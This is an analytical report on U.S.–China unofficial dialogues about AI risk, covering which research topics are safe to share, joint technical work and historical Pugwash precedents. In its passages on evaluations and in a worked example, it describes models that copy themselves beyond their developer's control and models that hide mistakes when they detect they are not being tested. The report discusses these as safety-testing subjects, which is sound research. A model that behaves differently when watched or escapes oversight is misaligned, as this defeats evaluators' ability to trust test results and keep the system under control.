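| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | How to organise risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | How a company audits a particular model, which may expose its design or training data |
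| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers most urgently need regulation, which may reveal what unreleased models can do |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Evidence from private experiments about which dangers are coming next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | When researchers should hold back their results | How companies protect model weights, the numbers that encode a model's abilities, because a thief could use the details |
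| Causes of accidents | Published research | New problems that a company has seen in its private models |
| Safety techniques | Methods that add little to a model's usefulness | Methods that also make it more capable |
| Tests of models | Tests of whether a model can escape human oversight | Tests of whether it can help build weapons |

Sharing some of what is in the right-hand column could prevent an accident, and Guest and Williams do not argue that dialogues must avoid all of it. They leave it to others to decide when sharing is worth the risk.

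They recommend three areas of technical safety research because progress in them is unlikely to make a rival's AI much more powerful. One is multi-agent safety, which concerns how several AI systems interact. Even simple trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when U.S. share prices briefly collapsed. No country can prevent such failures alone if the systems belong to different owners. Another is power aversion, which aims to stop an AI system from gathering money or influence that it does not need for its task. A power-averse system may be less capable, so a rival would gain little military advantage from the technique. The last is anomaly detection, which warns the operator when a system is behaving strangely or has received an input very unlike its training data. Participants could still reveal sensitive information if they explained how any of these methods worked on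 a particular private model.

Sharing methods of preventing misuse raises a different problem, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American who explained how to block requests for bomb-making instructions might also be helping a Chinese company block political criticism.

The advice on sharing tests depends on what they look for. To find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, testers try hard to get it to do so, for example by rewording their questions or giving it extra training. Anyone who learns their methods also learns something about getting dangerous help from a model. Guest and Williams think it is safer to share tests for what they call evasive capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a computer its developer does not control. It is hard to see how a country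 could use an AI system against a particular enemy if the system escapes everyone's control.

This distinction was always imperfect and has become harder to maintain since 2024. Guest and Williams acknowledged that methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself might help people build better AI agents for any purpose. A model also needs hacking skills to break out of a secure data centre, and could use the same skills to break into someone else's. As models have become better at finding security flaws, thorough tests of evasion have become more like tests of cyberattack skills.

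Even a carefully chosen subject can reveal something. If the Americans spend a whole morning on AI-designed pathogens, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has seen something alarming. News that a company has suddenly tightened its safety measures could have the same effect. This matters less when the danger is already public, as AI-aided hacking was by mid-2026.

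Guest and Williams also count a government's intentions among the riskier subjects to discuss, because doing so could expose national strategy. This is awkward for organisers, since correcting false beliefs about the other side's plans is one of the main reasons to hold these dialogues.

### Where the two countries already agree

Discussing a safe topic can still be unproductive if the two sides have no common ground on it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read each document in its original language and recorded which risks it mentioned and which kinds of governance it supported. They then rated the overlap between the two countries on each risk and kind of governance as strong, moderate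 or weak.

An analysis of U.S. and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Both sets include concerns about unreliable systems and algorithms that nobody can inspect. Both also include support for involving many groups in decisions about AI and for using AI itself to improve safety.

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues' *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the study, suggested dividing the topics among different groups. Governments would discuss the subjects closest to national security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of keeping those capabilities from terrorists. Governments and companies would work on technical standards for reliability, and industry groups would discuss how to show where online content came from. Track 2 dialogues would concentrate on new approaches to safety on which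 the two sides might already agree. This division fits the advice on leaks, because officials can get permission to reveal sensitive information more easily than professors, who usually cannot get it at all.

The researchers set aside subjects that were too sensitive or bound up with existing tensions between the two countries. But a politically sensitive subject isn't necessarily secret. American limits on chip exports to China are bitterly disputed, for example, but people can argue about them using published rules. Participants in the digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) did so, and recommended a system of controls that would separate civilian from military uses. They also wanted the two countries to work together where security concerns were less sensitive, such as on AI safety. Conversely, both governments want to keep bioweapons from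 terrorists, but the technical details are among the most dangerous things an expert could share.

Shared wording is limited evidence of agreement. Two governments can both call for "reliable" AI and mean different things by it, as they did with "autonomous weapons". A policy document also shows what a government or company wanted to say in public, which may differ from what it does. Documents can also go out of date: the American side of the comparison relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day the earlier version of the study came out.

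More recent evidence suggests that the common ground on extreme risks survived the change of president. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds the talks with Brookings, thinks misuse by non-state actors may be the most promising area for official cooperation. Loss of control is also open for discussion. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China about two weeks before the presidents' May summit to make "the American case" about it to Chinese counterparts.

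### Joint technical work

Working together on safety research carries more risk than talking about it, because partners may share software, computers or access to models. Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions about any joint project. Could it make the world's most advanced AI more capable? Could it help a rival catch up? Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid? Could a dishonest partner use it to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software?

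They ask these questions about four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers shared tools and computers, and evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

| Area | Could it make AI more capable or help a rival? | Could it expose secrets? | What could a dishonest partner do? |
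|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Usually not, if it only confirms what people already claim | Yes, for example about chips or data centre security | Build in a flaw that makes a cheat appear honest |
| Protocols | Very little, if they record existing knowledge | Very little, if they stay general | Push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because the tools have many uses | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Misuse shared computers or tamper with software |
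| Evaluations | Yes, if testers share ways of getting the best performance from a model | Yes for cyberattacks, less for false or biased answers | Little with shared test questions, more with access to a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas within either pair, and they do not think rivals should avoid the harder two. They looked only at the risks, so a harder area might still be the better choice if its benefits were large enough.

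Protocols are an easy topic to justify, because the participants would mostly be writing down what everyone already knows. Verification is a more surprising choice, because it may expose secrets. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how the guards and locks work, and designing a tamper-proof chip may require detailed knowledge of existing chips.

The argument for inspections is that designers can limit what each one reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Developers could also publish the software for an AI inspection and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. An encouraging precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. Those locks were simple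 enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. It is not yet clear that anyone can build AI inspections that are as easy to separate from secrets.

These studies come from a small circle. Saad Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. He was a lead author of both the technical study and the comparison of documents, and he commented on Guest and Williams's guide. Their similar conclusions are therefore unsurprising, and the similarity adds little to the evidence. Neither the guide nor the technical study cites a case in which a dialogue on AI leaked something important. That is mildly reassuring, though a government that discovered such a leak would have good reason not to announce it.

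### A worked example

Suppose an American researcher wants to give Chinese colleagues a method for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If a model were honest only during tests, the results of most other safety tests would be misleading.

The researcher writes pairs of tasks. In one version, the model does a company's accounts and can hide its own mistake. The other version is identical except for clues that it is a test, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model hides the mistake in 20 of 100 realistic cases but only two of 100 obvious tests, a developer who used only the obvious tests would badly underestimate the problem.

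The method would probably not make the most advanced AI more capable, because it measures behaviour rather than improving it. But developers sometimes train models to do well on popular tests. Training on this test could teach a model to notice subtler clues and hide its behaviour better, so the partners would want to keep some tasks out of any training data.

Sharing a few pages of invented accounting tasks would do little to help a rival catch up, but a large collection of realistic office tasks might be useful for training better AI agents. A researcher who shares tasks should leave out any special techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

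Discussing a test can expose other secrets, mainly through the subject of its tasks and through its results. A test about attacking a power grid might reveal something about national defences, while one about accounts would not. If the researcher mentions that the old version stopped working last month because a new model recognised it as a test, the Chinese participants learn that an unreleased American model has that ability.

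A dishonest partner could do little with a written method but much more in a joint test of unreleased models, which would give each side some access to the other's systems. However, a government that wanted its models to pass foreign inspections while behaving differently at home could use the written method to check whether the deception was convincing.

The safest arrangement would be for the two countries to share the testing method and some invented tasks, then each test its own models and keep the results private. Even without seeing the Chinese results, the Americans would benefit if a Chinese developer discovered before release that its model was deceptive.

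### Spies, false claims and influence

A well-chosen agenda does not protect participants from espionage, such as someone copying their phones at the hotel. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Guest and Williams deliberately left such espionage out of their guide and said they would welcome research on it.

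Founders Pledge recommends that organisers warn participants beforehand that some of the people they meet may have more than one role and may report everything they hear. Organisers can also declare certain subjects off limits. Guest and colleagues suggest banning the sharing of technical details that would help others build more powerful AI, and inviting people who are likely to obey that rule. Organisers can also leave out researchers who work on the most advanced models if the dialogue does not need them. This would reduce the danger of leaks but also exclude some of the people who best understand the risks.

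The other side may also say things that are untrue. In unofficial nuclear talks, for example, Chinese participants assured their counterparts that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge, which had supported those talks, warned against taking such statements at face value. A participant may be lying, repeating an official line or sincerely expressing a belief that the military does not share.

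Exaggeration could be particularly harmful in AI. A scientist who hints at a secret project over dinner may only want to impress people, but the listeners could then recommend a bigger programme of their own. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has written about misperceptions of AI, warns that countries could spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody can achieve. Guest and Williams suspect that governments with little information are more likely to overestimate a rival than to underestimate it, because security agencies tend to assume the worst. They admit that the evidence is mixed, since ChatGPT seems to have been better than many governments expected.

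The simplest defence against being misled is to ask the speaker, "How do I know what you say is true?" If the answer is unconvincing, the organisers can tell officials that the claim came without evidence. The debriefing after the meeting is a chance to discard doubtful claims before anyone repeats them in Washington. Intelligence analysts can then compare the remaining claims with other information. For instance, if a Chinese scientist says that no large secret AI project exists, analysts can check whether purchases of chips and other hardware are consistent with that.

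Comparing dialogues exposes contradictions better than it confirms claims. If participants in several meetings make the same claim, it may be true, or they may all have received the same instructions before leaving Beijing. Analysts may recognise a coordinated campaign when the same unusual phrase appears in several meetings, but only if the organisers share their notes.

Governments have used unofficial contacts for such campaigns before. During the Cold War, Soviet and East German intelligence agencies funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. Suspicion alone can do damage. One Reagan administration official described the Pugwash scientists as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse." Founders Pledge therefore advises organisers to investigate their own funders carefully.

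Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious too, because an American who warns that AI is dangerous may appear to be trying to slow China down. Founders Pledge openly describes dialogues as one of the few ways philanthropists can influence policy in closed societies, and a Chinese security official could reasonably call that an influence campaign. Founders Pledge recommends that American participants present a danger as something they worry about and ask what the Chinese think, without telling them what to do. This is sensible, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the question is a trick.

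Honest warnings about AI can also backfire, because explaining why it could cause a catastrophe usually requires explaining how powerful it might become. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people respond to such warnings by becoming keener for their own group to build it. They advise chairs to keep returning to safety and to spend little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning. That advice is hard to follow in a dialogue about national security. Guest and colleagues also offer only anecdotes to show how common the reaction is.

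### How independent are the Chinese participants?

Chinese participants need the Communist Party's permission to attend, so critics can fairly question whether they are independent experts. Guest and colleagues expect them to have closer ties to their government, on average, than the Americans do. The Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies, and it helps fund some AI research organisations directly, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These ties limit what Chinese participants can say, and Americans need to consider this when interpreting what they hear.

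The Pugwash meetings had the same imbalance between Soviet and Western scientists, and Guest and colleagues do not think the imbalance is a reason to exclude anyone. Founders Pledge argues that a dialogue can be informative even if the speakers are not free or honest. Americans can notice which institutions China sends, who speaks first, whether the others listen to a scientist who worries about safety, and which proposals make people uncomfortable. These clues are harder to script than a speech, though they are easy to misread.

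In unofficial nuclear talks, Chinese participants usually share much less than Americans, according to David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute that holds such talks with China. He still thought the United States benefited greatly, because China publishes so little about its nuclear weapons. The United States may not benefit as much from talks on AI, since Chinese companies and universities publish a great deal about it. Americans still lack information about the Chinese government's intentions, but Chinese participants are probably least free to discuss that subject.

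The American participants are not entirely independent either. Many are former officials, and some brief the Pentagon before and after they travel. But an American can usually criticise U.S. policy in front of foreigners without risking much, so the Chinese hear a wider range of opinions than they offer. If every Chinese participant supports Beijing's position, the Americans learn what that position is but little about what Chinese experts think.

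### Why organisers accept that both sides report home

Many organisers assume that everything important will reach both governments, and some welcome this. The former U.S. official who described the Thailand talks to DefenseScoop was sure that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report would deliver it faster.

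If a dialogue is meant to reassure a rival government, a spy who reports the reassurance accurately helps the organisers. Intelligence officers may also have better access to leaders than professors do, and their presence suggests that the government takes the meeting seriously. Founders Pledge also makes this argument, but it does not want dialogues to help anyone obtain secret information. Organisers can benefit from spies' reports without giving away secrets only if participants bring nothing to the meeting that their own government would mind seeing in a Chinese intelligence report.

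Participants want confidentiality even though they expect reports to go back to their governments. Founders Pledge suspects that this is because colleagues can easily monitor a formal session, whereas participants can choose which parts of a private conversation to report. Each government therefore receives an incomplete account, limited to what one of its own citizens thought it wise to write down.

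Reassurance through intelligence channels can also fail, because the people reading the reports may already have made up their minds, as Ken Alibek and his Soviet colleagues had about American biological weapons.

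## How can private experts' talks reach government decisions?

For a dialogue to influence a government decision, a participant who learns something useful has to pass it to someone with power, and that person has to decide differently because of it. Christian Ruhl's analysis for Founders Pledge is the fullest account of how this might happen, and it describes seven routes, which often overlap. Ruhl also managed a fund that pays for such dialogues, so he had an interest in finding that they work. He acknowledges that he meant to show how dialogues can work, not to prove that they do. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a shorter version for donors, makes the case more confidently, calling them a "promising philanthropic bet".

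Most of the historical evidence comes from the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. At the first one, 22 scientists from ten countries met in a Canadian fishing village.

### Correcting a threat assessment

Suppose American intelligence analysts suspect that China has a secret AGI programme. An American scientist asks about it at a dialogue and tells officials in Washington what the Chinese participants said. If the answers make the analysts less suspicious, policymakers receive a less alarming report, and a crash programme at home becomes harder to justify.

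How far the analysts should change their minds depends on how much they trust the speaker. Suppose they think there is a 40 percent chance that the programme exists, and a Chinese scientist denies that it does. An honest scientist would always deny a programme that did not exist. If Chinese scientists would also deny a real one nine times out of ten, the denial should lower the analysts' estimate only to about 38 percent. If they would deny a real one only three times out of ten, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. Ruhl therefore thinks trust between participants matters as well as the facts they exchange.

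Some misunderstandings are easier to clear up. Ruhl notes that Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how much control the White House has over Congress, the courts and the press. They might then read a hostile newspaper article as a signal from the president.

During the Cold War, the Soviet military kept even basic figures on the balance of forces so secret that Soviet moderates had to get them from foreign contacts, according to Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University. The moderates later used this information in policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev.

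The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes how Yang Fujia, a Chinese nuclear physicist who had visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1978, later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. But these visitors worked for the government and saw the tunnels themselves, while participants in private AI talks usually have to rely on what the others tell them.

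### Solving a problem that diplomats lack time for

Lobbyists often help legislators who already agree with them by doing research that the legislators' staff have no time to do. Ruhl thinks Track 2 experts can help diplomats in the same way, and calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". When governments already want an agreement but are stuck on a technical point, the experts can find an answer that both sides accept, and the diplomats can then adopt it. R. David Edelman, the former White House official who took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said in the Brookings podcast that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, and rely on outsiders for them.

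The best-known attempt concerned a ban on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating in the early 1960s. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet government had offered three inspections a year but withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

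At the 1962 Pugwash conference, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed using "black boxes", sealed automatic instruments that would record tremors inside the Soviet Union. By November the idea had reached the British parliament. The Press's *A-Test Ban* (1962), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's answer to a question about it. He said that the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they would help, but his advisers had found that the scheme would need a very large number of them and that somebody might interfere with them. The boxes might leave fewer tremors unexplained, but governments would still need a way to check the rest.

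In January 1963 the Soviet Union again offered three inspections a year. The United States, which had wanted ten to twelve, came down to seven. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written that spring, these concessions and the black boxes had made a settlement seem possible before the talks stalled again. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The boxes were meant to detect only underground tests. Because the treaty left out the problem the scientists were trying to solve, nobody used the boxes.

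The proposal may still have helped. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, were in a good position to judge, and both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. Ruhl believes that the boxes got deadlocked talks moving. But even if the boxes led to the Soviet offer of January 1963, that offer only restored what Moscow had been offering until late 1961.

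There were other influences too. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, twice visited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on Kennedy's behalf in 1962 and 1963 to get the stalled talks moving. In June 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed by secret messages to hold the final negotiations in Moscow. All this happened within a year, so it is very hard to say how much the scientists contributed.

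### Floating a proposal that governments can disown

One of Ruhl's interviewees described how officials use dialogues to release "trial balloons". An official suggests an idea to someone about to attend a dialogue. The participant raises it there without saying where it came from, watches the reaction, and reports back. Diplomats raise the idea in official talks only if the other side seemed interested.

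Floating an idea through private experts only works well if the other side suspects that the idea has some official support. Otherwise it has little reason to answer carefully. But participants also have to make clear that they do not speak for their government. The Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime in the United States, and a listener who mistakes a professor's private idea for an American offer may feel cheated when it comes to nothing. Officials who use this route want to be able to deny it afterwards, so there is unlikely to be good evidence of how often it works.

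### People who move in and out of government

Ideas can also reach a government when the people who hold them take jobs there. From the 1970s, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians. Many participants later became official negotiators, and they had already spent days hearing what the other side could accept. Observers widely credit the workshops with laying the groundwork for the Oslo Accords.

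Ruhl expects the same to happen with AI. Western governments have too few people who understand AI policy and even fewer who also know China, so anyone who has attended several dialogues is an attractive recruit. Ruhl acknowledges the risk that a small group with similar opinions becomes the main source of advice, and tells funders to support people with different views.

Officials also move from government into Track 2 dialogues. When a president loses an election, the appointees who ran the official talks lose their jobs, and some can continue the work in a Track 2 dialogue. If their party wins four years later, they can return to government without starting over. A dialogue might therefore preserve progress through an administration that has no interest in the talks, unless that administration discourages contact with China altogether.

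Henry Kissinger's career shows how private talks might influence government decisions, and how hard that influence is to prove. He attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s as a Harvard professor. In Prague in 1967, Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech involved in both Pugwash and his country's intelligence service, told him that the Soviets were worried about the United States and China becoming friendlier. Two years later Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser, and he went on to help improve relations with China. Ruhl takes the story from the historian Niall Ferguson but doubts that Pugwash made the difference. Kissinger had studied the European balance of power, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, so any adviser might have seen the opportunity.

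### Raising an issue's priority

Officials spend most of their time on urgent problems, so a danger several years away gets little attention. Scientists can warn them through public statements, private briefings, or a friend of the president who comes to a meeting. Even an unsuccessful discussion may have an effect. Ruhl suggests that if the Americans keep bringing long research reports on AI misuse and the Chinese bring nothing, the Chinese may start their own research to avoid embarrassment.

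Ruhl considers this the strongest of the seven routes, largely because one dialogue can reach two governments for less than a domestic campaign would cost. The best test of this route is Pugwash's influence on Soviet thinking about missile defence.

In the early 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make nuclear war more likely. A defence that could stop 100 missiles, for example, would be little use against an attack by 1,000. But a country that struck first and destroyed all but 80 of its enemy's missiles could then stop the whole retaliation, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to attack before the other did. The other side could also build more missiles to get through the defence, which would speed up the arms race.

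Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists of this, the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders, and the leaders therefore agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited each country to two defended sites. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examines each step of this argument. Martin and Ruhl belong to the same small research community, and each thanks the other for comments.

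There is good evidence for the first step. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, reports that American scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic later in the year, and two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* also describes a letter in which a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing their senior colleagues.

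Much of the persuading happened outside the main Pugwash conferences. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) gives a large share of the credit to a smaller U.S.-Soviet study group, which was proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962. The small meetings gave people who had met at the large conferences time to argue.

Less is known about what the Soviet scientists told their leaders. Some had personal or professional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the commission that dealt with arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. One Pugwash participant was a KGB agent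 who may have reported directly to the Soviet leadership. But Martin found very little evidence that any scientist directly urged a leader to limit missile defences.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, that hearing the argument led Soviet leaders to sign the treaty. They could have heard the same argument from American officials. They also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. And they may have already concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by signing. Martin thinks it about equally likely that they had lost hope in the technology or still had hopes for it. The scientists' warnings would have been crucial only if they still had hopes, so her estimate implies roughly an even chance that Pugwash was decisive. Given those odds, her description of the case as a "big win" for Track 2 diplomacy is generous.

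The treaty also needed an American signature. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted several things from it, including stability and a military advantage. In Martin's view, the treaty had little direct effect on the arms race, since the number of Soviet warheads kept rising quickly after 1972. But it was part of the first arms control agreement between the two superpowers alone, and it made later talks easier.

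Historians disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves. Kubbig writes that American scientists helped bring about a radical change in Moscow's position. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, they say that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion around policy and may have influenced policy directly.

The American scientists came to Pugwash with a policy worked out in advance. They had to convince counterparts who had known them for years and whose leaders were already inclined to agree. To repeat this, organisers of AI dialogues would need a proposal ready before the leaders want one.

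### Carrying messages in a crisis

In the summer of 2020, some people in the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise" before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly called his Chinese counterpart, General Li, to reassure him. "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time," he said.

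A former U.S. policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Ruhl that the fears had first arrived through unofficial dialogues. In this account, Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks with American institutions. The institutions passed the warning on until it reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official telephone link to tell the Chinese that no attack was coming.

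If this is right, it is the clearest known case of a U.S.-China dialogue affecting a decision. But the link between the dialogues and the phone call rests on that one anonymous interview. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted his call. Both accounts could be true, because the Pentagon may have learned of the fears in more than one way, but in that case the call might have happened without the dialogues. The unofficial talks also only conveyed the warning. The reassurance had to come from an official like Milley, because professors could not promise that the United States would not attack.

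Ruhl imagines a similar use of dialogue contacts in an AI crisis. American intelligence notices that China has assembled an enormous number of chips and suspects that it is about to train a transformative AI system. Americans who know leading Chinese scientists from a dialogue ask them whether this is true and whether the plan is safe. But a scientist who answered honestly might give away a state secret, which would be more dangerous the more serious the crisis was. The scientist would have much more to fear than a Chinese official who wants to send a warning, as in 2020.

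### Why success is hard to prove

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first study to compare official mediators, unofficial mediators and combinations of the two across a large number of conflicts. Official mediators tended to do better than unofficial ones because they have more resources and more ways to pressure the parties, but combined efforts could do better than either kind alone. Ruhl reports that adding unofficial tracks made official mediation more effective by a factor of 1.2. For example, if official mediators alone would succeed in 40 out of 100 conflicts, they would succeed in about 48 with unofficial help.

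Ruhl himself calls this weak evidence. People in a mild dispute may be more willing to accept mediators, and organisers may choose easy disputes so that they can show results. Parties who badly want a settlement may invite every kind of help, then succeed because of their determination. Böhmelt used a statistical model that allows for mediators not entering conflicts at random. This deals with part of the problem, but the parties' determination could also affect which mediators they invite. The evidence also concerns mediation, in which a third party helps two sides settle a conflict, whereas American and Chinese AI experts usually talk without a mediator and are not trying to end a war.

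Case histories have a different bias, toward success. Organisers need donors, which gives them a reason to publicise successes, while a dialogue that achieved nothing rarely gets a history. Ruhl admits that self-promotion makes some of the famous claims hard to evaluate. Several accounts of Pugwash's work were written by participants or people close to it. Academics may also be biased toward explanations that emphasise ideas. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few "bare-bones accounts" of the economic pressures on it.

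Even neutral historians have trouble finding records. Kraft and colleagues point out that many documents about nuclear weapons are still classified, and Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) adds that the Pugwash conferences were private. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). Confidentiality lets participants speak freely, but it also makes it hard to find out later whether they achieved anything.

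Successes can stay hidden as well as failures, because a leader who takes an idea from a rival country's scientists has good political reasons to keep quiet about it. Gorbachev was an exception. He told Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for many years, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a funder's summary of Rubinson's work. Gorbachev may have been polite, but he had no fundraising reason to exaggerate Pugwash's influence.

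Supporters of dialogues can reply that a few big successes would justify the cost of many failures. The American branch of Pugwash wanted only $50,000 for 1963, roughly $500,000 in today's money, and in most years it had to manage with about half that. A small contribution to one nuclear treaty would be worth far more. Martin makes this argument to justify studying a famous success instead of a typical dialogue. It is a fair reason to study Pugwash, but a donor considering a new dialogue also needs to know how many other dialogues achieved nothing, and nobody seems to have counted them.

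### Is a party-state easier to influence?

Evangelista found that the Soviet system, though it tolerated no independent politics, sometimes made it easier for foreigners to influence policy. The general secretary of the Communist Party held so much power that reformers who won him over could defeat strong opposition from the military and the arms industry. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista argues that when the system opened up after 1989, people with foreign contacts became freer to promote their ideas but less effective at getting them adopted.

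The Chinese Communist Party modelled its state on the Soviet one, with a Politburo and a general secretary, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further. Ruhl therefore thinks the route Evangelista described might work in Beijing, though he calls this a major uncertainty. Kubbig, however, thought Libya, another centralised state, was especially difficult for scientific diplomacy because everything there depended on Colonel Qaddafi. Concentrated power helps outsiders only if the leader is willing to listen, because they have no one else to approach.

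American scientists have tried before to hold talks with Chinese scientists like those they held with Soviet scientists. Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) describes how the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky set out to do this as chairman of the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, which now hosts the forum for dialogue organisers. The committee's private talks with the Soviets in the 1980s had been productive, while China had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control agreement.

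Gordon Barrett's *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018) uses newly available Chinese archives to study China's involvement in Pugwash from 1957 to 1964. Senior party officials helped choose the scientists who went, shaped what they said and set their goals, such as winning over sympathetic foreigners and showing solidarity with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also tried to control its delegation, but with mixed success, and its control had loosened by the time missile defence came up. Barrett's evidence is old and comes from a much poorer and more isolated China. It also concerns what the delegates said abroad, and a delegate who follows a script in a meeting can still report honestly at home.

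When Pugwash began, it was almost the only way Soviet scientists could discuss nuclear policy with Americans. Chinese AI researchers today read American papers the day they appear and often write papers with American colleagues. They would probably have seen most American arguments about AI safety without a dialogue, so any single meeting is likely to change fewer minds than Pugwash did. But they may still lack a chance to question the people who make those arguments and judge whether they are sincere.

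The largest difference is in what the leaders would have to give up. Missile defence belonged to the state, so Brezhnev could settle the question by signing a treaty, and by 1972 Soviet leaders may have doubted that it would ever work. AI is mostly in the hands of companies, and Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on it, so Xi would have to restrain an industry that he wants to grow.

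## Did unofficial talks shape the official U.S.-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026?

The United States and China held official talks on AI in 2024 and have held them again since 2026. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout, even during the long gap between the official talks. They probably influenced what officials discussed, but there is little sign that they caused the official talks.

### The first official talks

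Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own account. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares the two accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but they issued no joint statement and announced no joint project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to U.S. restrictions on their AI industry, such as limits on chip exports.

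Neither side got the talks it wanted. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation hoped to get the export controls lifted, and the United States rejected any deal that traded chips for safety measures. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained in private that the Chinese had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier AI. A few months later, the United States hosted AI safety institutes from several countries in San Francisco and did not invite China.

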